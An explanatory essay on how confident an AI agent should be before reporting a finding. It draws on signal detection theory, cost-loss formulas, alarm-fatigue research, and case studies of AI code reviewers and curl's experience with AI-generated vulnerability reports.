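# How confident an AI must be before it reports a finding, and who decides

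## What a reporting threshold is and what it trades off

A reporting threshold is how likely a finding must be to be real before an AI agent reports it. Software companies use these agents to look for bugs in code, hospitals use them to look for tumours on scans, and online platforms use them to look for threats in messages. In each job, the agent notices many things it is unsure of. A person has to check whatever it reports, which takes time. The threshold therefore affects both how much of that time is wasted on false alarms and how many real problems go unreported.

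Suppose an agent reads through a software library and comes across a function that may write past the end of its memory buffer. It puts the probability that this is a real bug at 30%. Something an agent has noticed that may be a real problem is a *finding*, and the person or body that gets the report and must act on it is the *recipient*. (When the report is about an AI's own work, the recipient is the *overseer*.)

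The finding might go to the security team of a bank that will put the library into its payment system tomorrow. An engineer there can check it in an hour, and a real bug could be very expensive, so the team wants to know. It might instead go to the volunteer who maintains the library in her evenings and already has forty unread reports. She only wants to hear about bugs the agent is nearly sure of. The evidence and the agent's 30% confidence are the same in both cases, but a threshold of 10% might suit the bank and one of 80% the volunteer, because missed bugs and false alarms affect them differently.

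### The four outcomes and the base rate

Reporting a real problem is a *hit*, and staying silent about one is a *miss*. Reporting a harmless item is a *false positive*, and staying silent about one is a *correct silence*. Misses include both problems the agent never noticed and problems it noticed but held back. Lowering the threshold recovers only the problems it held back.

*Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real problems that the agent reports. *Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of reported findings that are real. The *base rate* is the share of examined items that contain a real problem.

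Suppose an agent examines 10,000 items, of which 1% are real problems. It flags 90% of the real problems (its recall) and 5% of the harmless items.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 90 hits | 495 false positives | 585 |
| Not reported | 10 misses | 9,405 correct silences | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Those error rates look respectable, yet only 90 of the 585 reports are real, a precision of about 15%. The harmless items outnumber the real ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them swamps a large share of the real ones. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any recall $r$, base rate $b$ and share $f$ of harmless items flagged:

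$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.154$$

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that $r$ and $f$ stay the same for a detector at a given threshold, while precision depends on how common real problems are. If only one item in 1,000 is a real problem, the same agent produces 9 hits and about 500 false positives, and its precision drops below 2%. If half the items are real problems, its precision is about 95%.

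So a detector's good record in one setting may be a poor guide to how it will do in another. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a lie detector test that catches half of the people who lie. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are lying. Among employees of whom one in 1,000 is a spy, the figure is 0.4%. Computer security has the same problem, and Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are therefore the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems.

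### Why moving the threshold swaps one error for the other

Signal detection theory, which developed in the psychology of perception, separates how much information a detector has from how readily it reports a finding. Heeger's New York University lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, describe equally trained radiologists who have the same information from a CT scan but apply different criteria for reporting a tumour. One thinks a missed tumour may be fatal while a false alarm leads only to a routine biopsy, so he reports tumours readily. A colleague who worries about needless surgery, and expects the next check-up to catch any real tumour, reports them less often.

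The theory reduces the evidence about each item to a single score, which here would be how suspicious the item looks to the agent. Real problems score higher on average than harmless items, but some look no more suspicious than some harmless items, so a plot of the scores shows two overlapping bell curves. The threshold is a vertical line through the plot, and the agent reports everything to the right of it. While the curves overlap, no position of the line eliminates both false positives and missed problems. Moving it to the right removes false positives, but it also removes hits.

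The measure of the overlap is $d'$ ("d-prime"), the distance between the peaks of the two curves divided by their spread. It does not depend on where the line stands. Recall and the share of harmless items flagged are enough to calculate it:

$$d' = z(r) - z(f) = 1.282 + 1.645 \approx 2.93$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With $d'$ fixed at 2.93, the model gives the same agent's results at any other threshold. The last row of the table shows a better detector, with a $d'$ of 4.

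| Detector and threshold | Hits | Misses | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, lower threshold | 99 | 1 | 2,715 | 3.5% |
| Same agent, original threshold | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Same agent, higher threshold | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| Better detector | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |

Lowering the threshold finds nine more bugs but adds 2,220 false reports, while raising it removes 396 false reports but misses 17 more bugs. Only the better detector finds more bugs than the original while making fewer false reports. More information can improve a detector. Heeger gives the example of a second, different kind of scan, and a bug-hunting agent might run the suspect code to see whether it crashes.

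The National Research Council illustrates the same trade-off with 10,000 hypothetical employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than any real polygraph. A low threshold catches eight spies but implicates 1,598 loyal employees. A high threshold implicates only 39 loyal employees but misses eight of the ten spies, and it still classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way to judge a detector of rare things. In the bug example, an agent that never reported anything would be 99% accurate.

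The exact numbers depend on the assumption that both curves are normal and equally wide, which real confidence scores can break. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four small open language models on factual questions and found that the ratio of the two spreads ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, depending on the model. Unequal spreads would change the counts in the table but not the direction of the trade-off, since a stricter threshold can never add a hit.

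Language models can shift their criterion when a prompt gives them a reason to. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5 and two other models simple two-way choices, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, and varied which answer the prompt described as risky. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models mostly did the same. But the instruction sometimes changed $d'$ as well, by as much as 41% for GPT-5 in one task, so asking a model to be more careful may also change how well it tells the two answers apart. The study tested only classification, not searching for findings.

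### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold stated as a probability is only useful if the agent's confidence is a reliable guide to whether its findings are real. *Calibration* is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If it is well calibrated, 80% of the findings it calls 80% likely are real. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates real findings from false ones, even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows psychologists in calling discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", which is different from "sensitivity" in medicine.

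An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Cacioli imagines a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. A bug-hunting agent like this would report everything at a threshold of 85% and nothing at 95%. Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, a subject who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. This subject is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 99.5% would perfectly separate the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

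Bad calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, which is a failure to give real findings higher confidence than false ones. With enough checked findings, a developer can work out how often a finding labelled "99%" is real and correct the label. Relabelling doesn't help an agent that gives every finding the same number. Discrimination determines which trade-offs between misses and false positives are possible, and calibration lets a recipient choose a threshold that produces the one they intend.

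Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Most measurements come from question answering, where *abstention* (declining to answer) corresponds to not reporting, and *coverage* is the share of questions answered. For an agent that reports findings, coverage is the share of candidate findings it reports.

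*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROC scores, which measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% with a well-calibrated confidence signal and an AUROC of 0.71 requires discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95, well above that of any method reported for such questions.

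An average can also hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared 33 frontier models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but its AUROC was 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. A threshold that worked for that model on applied subjects would have been meaningless on natural science. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more useful confidence, either. In Cacioli's main test, the most accurate of the four models discriminated worst. These figures are a reason to measure discrimination in agents that report bugs, tumours or threats, but they can't replace that measurement because none of this work tested such agents.

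### Four meanings of "tolerance for false positives"

A recipient's *tolerance* is how many false positives they say they will accept. "I can live with 5% false positives" sounds precise, but it could mean any of these:

- **A minimum confidence per finding.** The agent reports nothing that has more than a 5% chance of being false.
- **A share of reports.** No more than 5% of the reports are false, which is to say that precision is at least 95%.
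- **A share of harmless items.** The agent flags no more than 5% of the items that have nothing wrong with them.

Someone with a fixed amount of time may instead state their tolerance as a *number of false reports per week*, say five. Suppose the agent from the worked example examines its 10,000 items every week, with the same bell curves and well-calibrated confidence, and sets its threshold as low as each tolerance allows.

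| What the recipient means | Real problems reported | False reports | Chance that the weakest report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% confidence in each finding | 13 | fewer than 1 | 95% |
| 5% of reports are false | 23 | about 1 | 87% |
| Five false reports a week | 36 | 5 | 68% |
| 5% of harmless items flagged | 90 | 495 | 1.7% |

The agent and the code are the same in every row. A maintainer who wanted the threshold in the second row but got the one in the last would receive 495 false reports a week instead of the one she expected. A bank that needed the last row's threshold but was given the first row's would hear about only 13 of its 100 bugs.

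The difference between the top two rows is easy to overlook. A batch of reports can be good on average and still include poor ones at the end, because the strong findings offset them. Statisticians call the expected share of false reports the false discovery rate. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) describes settings in which a standard procedure held this rate to 5%, yet the last discovery on the list was false more than 30% of the time. It argues that the analyst should judge each discovery on its own, since she can always leave the last one out. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) warns that people who treat the average as their confidence in a single finding are systematically, and often severely, over-optimistic.

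An easy and more damaging mistake is to confuse the share of harmless items that are flagged with the share of reports that are false. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives the example of 1,000 drug trials in which 100 of the drugs work. A test that wrongly passes 5% of the useless drugs produces 45 false positives alongside 80 true ones, so 36% of the positive results are false. Weather forecasters call the first quantity the "false alarm rate" and the second the "false alarm ratio". Each divides the number of false alarms by a different total in the table of four outcomes, so the table's layout matters. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a published correction, explains among other things that an earlier work by the same authors had reversed the standard layout. In security, Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy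 Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that two decades after Axelsson's warning there was still no clear understanding of what a "low" false alarm rate is.

Over time, one of these measures can also change while the others stay the same. Suppose the agent keeps the threshold that flags 5% of harmless items and its workload doubles to 20,000 items a week. The share of harmless items flagged and the share of reports that are false don't change, but the number of false reports doubles to 990 a week. If instead real problems become ten times rarer, the weekly number of false reports hardly changes, but the share of reports that are false rises from 85% to 98%.

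A reporting threshold is a minimum confidence because that is the only tolerance that can be applied to a single finding. Other tolerances, such as "five false reports a week", describe a whole batch. To turn one of those into a threshold, someone has to know how many items the agent will examine, how many are likely to be real, and how well the agent tells real ones from false ones. They have to redo the calculation when any of these changes.

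## Working out the threshold from the recipient's costs

The bank and the volunteer in the opening example wanted different thresholds for the same finding. Working those thresholds out takes three quantities, all in the same unit, such as hours of work:

- $S$ is what a true report is worth to the recipient, compared with hearing nothing.
- $V$ is the cost of checking a report, whether it is true or false.
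- $F$ is any further harm that a false report does, such as a needless repair or lost trust.

A true report leaves the recipient better off by $S - V$, and a false one leaves them worse off by $V + F$. Silence counts as zero. If $p$ is the probability that the finding is real, the average value of reporting it is

$$p\,(S - V) - (1-p)(V + F) = p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

The agent should report when this is above zero. Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $p\,(S+F) > V+F$, so the rule is to report when

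$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

OpenAI published the same expression, with different names for its terms, in December 2025. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer that is meant to make the comments on proposed software changes with the highest expected benefit. That benefit is the saving from a correct comment, $S$, times the probability that the comment is correct, $p$, minus the cost of having a person check it, $V$, and minus the damage from a false alarm, $F$, times the probability that the comment is wrong. This gives $p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$, as above. A comment is worth making when the total is above zero, so the threshold is also the same. The post gives no values for $S$, $V$ or $F$, and it calls OpenAI's own balance between precision and recall "an opinionated guess".

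With some invented but plausible costs, in hours, the two recipients come out like this:

| Recipient | $S$ | $V$ | $F$ | Threshold | Value of reporting a 30% finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's security team | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2/51, about 4% | gains 13.3 hours |
| Volunteer maintainer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2/5, or 40% | loses 0.5 hours |

The opening example suggested a threshold of 80% for the volunteer. With the same $S$ and $V$, she would want a threshold that high only if each false report caused her 11 hours of harm on top of the hour she spent checking it.

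The formula has no separate term for a miss. Silence is the baseline, so $S$ already includes the damage that a true report prevents, and adding a penalty for misses would count that damage twice. $S$ depends on the kind of finding as well as on the recipient. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. Reading the report takes more effort than the fix is worth, so $V$ exceeds $S$, the threshold is above 100%, and the reviewer should not report the typo even when it is certain.

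Some agents produce a suspicion score instead of a probability. For them Botzer and colleagues give an equivalent rule from signal detection theory, which sets the threshold as a ratio: how many times likelier the evidence must be if the problem is real than if the item is harmless. With a base rate of $b$, the ratio is

$$\beta = \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{V+F}{S-V}$$

At a base rate of 1%, the bank needs evidence that is 4 times likelier from a real bug, and the volunteer needs evidence that is 66 times likelier. The agent from the first section, which examined 10,000 items with 100 real bugs among them, would then produce these results:

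| Threshold | Bugs reported | False reports | Net value to the bank | Net value to the volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 84 | 259 | 3,598 hours | −266 hours |
| 40% | 51 | 19 | 2,461 hours | 115 hours |

The agent finds 33 more bugs at the bank's setting, but the volunteer would be better off with no agent than with one set that way. The bank would lose more than 1,100 hours if it used the volunteer's setting.

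### The same rule in medicine and weather forecasting

Doctors have long used this argument to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic version by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. It compares $B$, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, with $H$, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

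$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Substituting $B = S - V$ and $H = V + F$ into this formula gives the reporting rule.

Doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds looked implausibly far from those they applied in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the original model left out the patient's own values. They add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has twice the threshold.

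They also warn against counting an outcome twice. Doctors do this when they define a disease by the event they want to prevent, such as another blood clot, which counts the event in both the probability and the benefit. An agent would make a similar mistake if it called a bug more likely because the bug would be dangerous. The danger belongs in $S$, and $p$ should reflect only how likely the bug is to be real.

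Weather forecasters have a simpler version of the reporting rule, called the cost-loss model, which dates back to the early twentieth century and which Murphy applied to probability forecasts in 1966. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a user who can either pay $C$ to protect against bad weather or risk losing $L$. If bad weather has probability $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so the user should protect when $p > C/L$. This is the reporting rule with $V = C$, $S = L$ and $F = 0$. Richardson quotes $C/L$ ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, so an orchard owner should act on a 10% chance of damaging weather but a road crew should not.

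One forecast can serve both of them if it is stated as a probability. Richardson compared yes/no rain forecasts from a European weather centre with probability forecasts for the same days. The yes/no forecasts gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but they were worthless to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The probability forecasts were worth more to everyone and helped a much wider range of users, because each user could act at their own threshold.

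This is a good reason for an agent to keep its estimate separate from the decision about whom to tell. Its 30% estimate can go into both the bank's calculation and the volunteer's. But a forecast takes seconds to read, while a finding may take an hour to check, so it usually makes sense to apply the volunteer's threshold before anything reaches her.

### When the recipient can read only so many reports

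The rule assumes that the recipient has time for every report worth checking. At a threshold of 40%, the volunteer would get 70 reports, or 70 hours of work. If she has only 20 hours, the agent should rank its findings by expected value and send her the top 20. When $S$, $V$ and $F$ are the same for every finding, these are the 20 most likely to be real. In the worked example, the twentieth is about 90% likely to be real, so her limited time raises the threshold from 40% to about 90%.

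When some findings matter more than others, the most likely ones may not be the best to report. Suppose one finding is 90% likely to be a minor bug worth 4 hours, and another is 20% likely to be a serious one worth 50. With $V$ and $F$ at one hour each, reporting the minor bug is worth 2.5 hours on average and reporting the serious one is worth 8.2, so the less likely finding should go first. If some findings take much longer to check than others, it is reasonable to rank them by expected value per hour of checking.

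A fixed number of reports can also include findings that aren't worth reading. If real bugs became ten times rarer, the twentieth finding on the volunteer's list would be less than 8% likely to be real, and checking it wouldn't be worth her time. The agent should then send fewer than 20. The threshold implied by her costs is a minimum even when she has time to spare, and the agent has reason to raise it when her time is limited.

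If the agent sends more reports than the recipient can read, some go unread, and those may not be the weakest. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision. It cites one large security operation where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. If analysts took such alerts in order of arrival and got through half of them, they would, on average, leave half of the real attacks unexamined.

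### What false reports do to the next report

So far $F$ has been one hour, which covers the time spent on a needless repair. But a recipient who has read several false reports may also ignore the next true one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it mainly with alarms in simulated control rooms and cockpits.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, paid people to do a tracking task and to respond quickly to warnings. People responded quickly when most warnings were true, and still mostly did when 39% were, but they responded slowly when only 25% were. Getty and colleagues considered this close to the best strategy for the payments on offer.

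Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so a student might answer about half of the alarms when half were true. People who respond this way to an agent whose reports look alike will ignore its true reports as often as its false ones.

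False alarms can make a warning system worse than having none. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also went off falsely 32 times. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a failure, while a group with no alarm took 0.91 seconds and a group whose alarm was always right took 0.41. They were also worse than the group with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings, and their tracking suffered even while the alarm was silent. Another group had an alarm that missed 32 of the 40 failures but never went off falsely, and they responded to it in 0.37 seconds.

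False alarms are not always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, while systems prone to misses appeared to hurt performance.

Whether people can check an alarm seems to matter a great deal. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. The alarm itself stayed the same, and they changed its precision from 10% to 90% by changing how often real faults occurred. At a precision of 10%, people behaved like this:

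| Experiment | Could people check an alarm? | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Ignored most, and acted on about 16% by the end |
| 2 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked almost all |
| 3 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked most |
| 4 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Ignored most |

In the first experiment, 16 of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less ignored more than 90% of them. Nobody in the second experiment did so at the two lowest precisions, though checking the alarms took time from their other work. If a bug-hunting agent attaches an input that crashes the program, the recipient has this kind of quick check, which lowers $V$ and may also make the recipient less likely to ignore the next report. The fourth experiment suggests this may not be enough for someone as busy as the volunteer with forty unread reports.

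Evidence from hospitals points the same way but is weaker. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts, of which 30 found negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some staff had deliberately disabled alarms. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study was cross-sectional and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so the number of alerts may not have caused the difference. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians described overriding most alerts, appropriate or not, after too many false ones. Quality and safety leaders worried more about an alert that failed to appear.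 A threshold based only on the leaders' concerns would leave out the clinicians' $V$ and $F$.

None of these experiments used an AI agent that reports findings, and people may respond to one differently. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study of junior doctors who, as far as is known, had used only rule-based alerts, raises the possibility that busy doctors will automatically accept AI alerts because they are usually right. People also have to discover that a report was false before it can reduce their trust. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on an adviser to the quality of its advice only when they learned the correct answers. A maintainer who runs the suspect code will find out that a report was false, but one who patches a harmless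 function without testing it wastes the patch and may go on trusting the agent.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out how lost trust affects the best threshold. They estimate that running to help the shepherd boy costs the villagers \$60 and that a wolf eats \$600 worth of sheep. If the villagers kept coming despite false alarms, the boy should, by the cost-loss rule, cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings might be false.

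In the simplest version of their model, every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, and the share of people who respond to warnings equals the warning threshold $t$. If protection costs almost nothing, the losses that warnings prevent are proportional to

$$t \times \int_t^1 p\,dp = \frac{t\,(1-t^2)}{2}$$

This is largest at $t = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule puts the threshold near zero. With a milder loss of trust and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts expected costs by more than half. The saving is less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, a combination that may be common in bug hunting. Roulston and Smith assumed these response curves and say that the real relationship is poorly understood.

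The same effect can go into $F$. Suppose each false report makes the volunteer 2% less likely to open the agent's next batch, which would be worth 115 hours to her. That adds 2.3 hours to $F$ and raises her threshold from 40% to 59%. The same 2% drop for the bank's team, whose next batch would be worth 3,598 hours, would add about 72 hours to $F$ and raise the bank's threshold from 4% to about 60%. These are only first estimates, since a new threshold changes what the next batch is worth. But they show that a low threshold suits a recipient with a lot at stake only if its staff keep reading the reports.

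A bank can make reading the reports part of someone's job. Similarly, where misses have very serious consequences and operators can't check alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots have for collision warnings. OpenAI can't give such orders to the developers who use its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say they accepted somewhat lower recall to keep developers' trust, because users bypass noisy tools. They accept far more false alarms from the automated checks that help train OpenAI's code-writing models, where no developer reads each warning.

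### Between reporting and dropping

An agent that is unsure of a finding can often investigate further. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease that determine when a doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them.

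The same reasoning applies to an agent that can try to crash the program before it reports a bug. Suppose the attempt costs $T$, and it appears to confirm a share $s$ of real bugs and a share $f$ of false ones. If the agent then reports only what it has confirmed, testing is better than dropping the finding when

$$p > \frac{T + f\,(V+F)}{s\,(S-V) + f\,(V+F)}$$

and better than reporting it untested when

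$$p < \frac{(1-f)(V+F) - T}{(1-f)(V+F) + (1-s)(S-V)}$$

With $T$ equivalent to 0.1 hours, $s = 80\%$ and $f = 5\%$, and the original costs for both recipients, the ranges are:

| Recipient | Drop | Test first | Report untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's security team | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 15% | above 15% |
| Volunteer maintainer | below 8% | 8% to 72% | above 72% |

The agent should report the finding from the opening example, at 30%, straight to the bank. Testing first would miss one real bug in five, and the bank loses more from missed bugs than it saves by avoiding false reports. The agent can still run the test after reporting. For the volunteer, the agent should test first. If the program crashes, the probability that the bug is real rises to 87%, and the agent sends her a report with the evidence attached. If it doesn't crash, the probability falls to 8%, and the agent doesn't send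 a report.

Batching lowers $V$ when part of the work is the same for every report. If the volunteer spends 20 of her 60 minutes setting up the software, checking five reports together takes 44 minutes each, and her threshold drops from 40% to about 35%. Batching also delays reports. Saving 16 minutes per report justifies the delay for a bug that can wait until the weekend, but a weekly digest would come too late for a bank that installs the library tomorrow.

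The agent can also report a finding at once but label it as uncertain. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that "likelihood alarms", which show how likely a problem is, improve decisions when people have no other information. Labels make the most sense when several recipients with different thresholds share one feed, or when someone can skip a weak report in seconds. They do little for a recipient who has to investigate a report before she can safely dismiss it. Hospitals have tried a related idea, alerts in tiers of urgency, but the evidence described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* comes from single-site studies.

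Keeping the finding in a log that nobody has to read takes the least of the recipient's time. This suits findings just below the threshold that later evidence could change, such as a weak suspicion about a function that crashes a month later. A log doesn't help if the problem does damage before the agent or a person rereads the entry, so a finding that is urgent and above the recipient's threshold should never go only in the log.

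## Security findings: what developers and maintainers will accept

Software developers rarely say how many hours a bug report is worth, but what they fix, ignore and refuse gives some idea of their thresholds. Many now get more AI-generated findings than they can handle, and their reactions have varied widely. In 2026 the browser maker Mozilla reportedly invited an AI company to send findings in bulk, while the team behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped taking security reports for five weeks.

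### A code reviewer that developers can ignore

The OpenAI code reviewer from the previous section is part of the company's coding agent, Codex. It comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a program) before anyone merges them. Because developers can ignore it, Trębacz and colleagues first reduced noise to improve precision, and then raised recall as far as they could without making the reviewer less reliable.

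Part of the improvement came from a better detector. Most earlier tools showed a model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. With that view and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review helped further.

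A written guideline then moves the reviewer towards precision or recall. The guidelines Trębacz and colleagues gave it ranged from reporting only critical problems it was certain of to sharing "as many findings as possible". A team can put its own guideline in the request or in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents kept with the code. A company could ask for every suspected problem in its payment library but only the worst problems in a prototype. But because these guidelines are in words, a team can ask for fewer comments without knowing what precision it will get.

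Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for code that people wrote and 46% for code that Codex wrote. These rates only roughly measure precision, because an author may ignore a real bug or change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer. If they are close, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check, the average comment is worth reading when catching a real bug saves at least about twice that time. The weakest comments may not be worth reading even then. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, though people who leave reactions may not be typical.

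Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation an AI reviewer could use to find bugs that people had already confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation it took to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs. Extra computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. The test covered only known bugs, so it couldn't show whether any new findings were correct.

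The checker that helps train OpenAI's code-writing models can be more sensitive than one that reviews real code, because nobody has to read its warnings. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended. False alarms still do some harm in training, because a model optimised too strongly to satisfy the checker may start writing overly cautious or stylised code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat training and review separately and warn that a single checker for both could fail at both.

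They also worry that teams will take a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. That would be a particularly bad mistake with this reviewer, since OpenAI tuned it not to report doubtful findings.

### Earlier limits at Google, Mozilla and Ubisoft

Google set a numerical limit on false positives long before language models reviewed code. Its Tricorder platform ran automated checks on proposed changes, and each check had to keep its "effective false positives" below 10%. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an effective false positive as a warning on which the developer takes no positive action. Under this definition, a correct warning counts as false if nobody acts on it, and a wrong one doesn't if it prompts a useful clean-up. If developers clicked "Not useful" too often on a check's warnings, the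 Tricorder team turned the check off until its author improved it.

By that definition, the Codex reviewer's rate would be about 47%, nearly five times Google's limit. That doesn't make it a worse tool, because many of Google's checks looked for simple mistakes, and a developer can reasonably accept more false alarms from a reviewer that finds bugs that would take a day to track down.

RevMate, an AI tool for code reviewers, had a much lower success rate. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) tested it at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*. A language model drafted comments on a proposed change, a second step discarded the irrelevant ones, and a human reviewer decided which of the rest to use. Reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They marked another 14.6% at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft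 as useful tips.

RevMate would have failed Google's test badly, but it took reviewers a median of only 43 extra seconds per change, which Olewicki and colleagues considered reasonable. Developers saw only the comments that a reviewer had approved. A tool can therefore use a low threshold for showing drafts to a reviewer, who can dismiss them in seconds, and still send very few comments to the developer who has to fix the code.

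### curl: from invented bugs to too many real ones

Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain curl, which has billions of installations. The project stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after what its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called an "explosion in AI slop reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe a report in which the faulty function didn't exist and the crash had never happened.

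That was a simple problem of precision, and it didn't last. In March the project began taking reports through the bounty platform HackerOne again, still without paying for them (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). About 15% or 16% of the reports that followed described real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts. By May reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and were better than ever, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The team then took no security reports from 1 July to 3 August (Pinggy, *curl's Summer of Bliss*, 2026). During one week in October, about ten new reports came in each day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

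Better reports take more work to assess. According to Stenberg's slides, each one takes hours to days. A maintainer can reject a report of an invented crash once she finds that the function it names doesn't exist, but if a report is technically correct, she must work out whether the problem could hurt anyone.

A batch of findings from Anthropic shows how much depends on what the recipient counts as real. In autumn 2026 curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software for security problems. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

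| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

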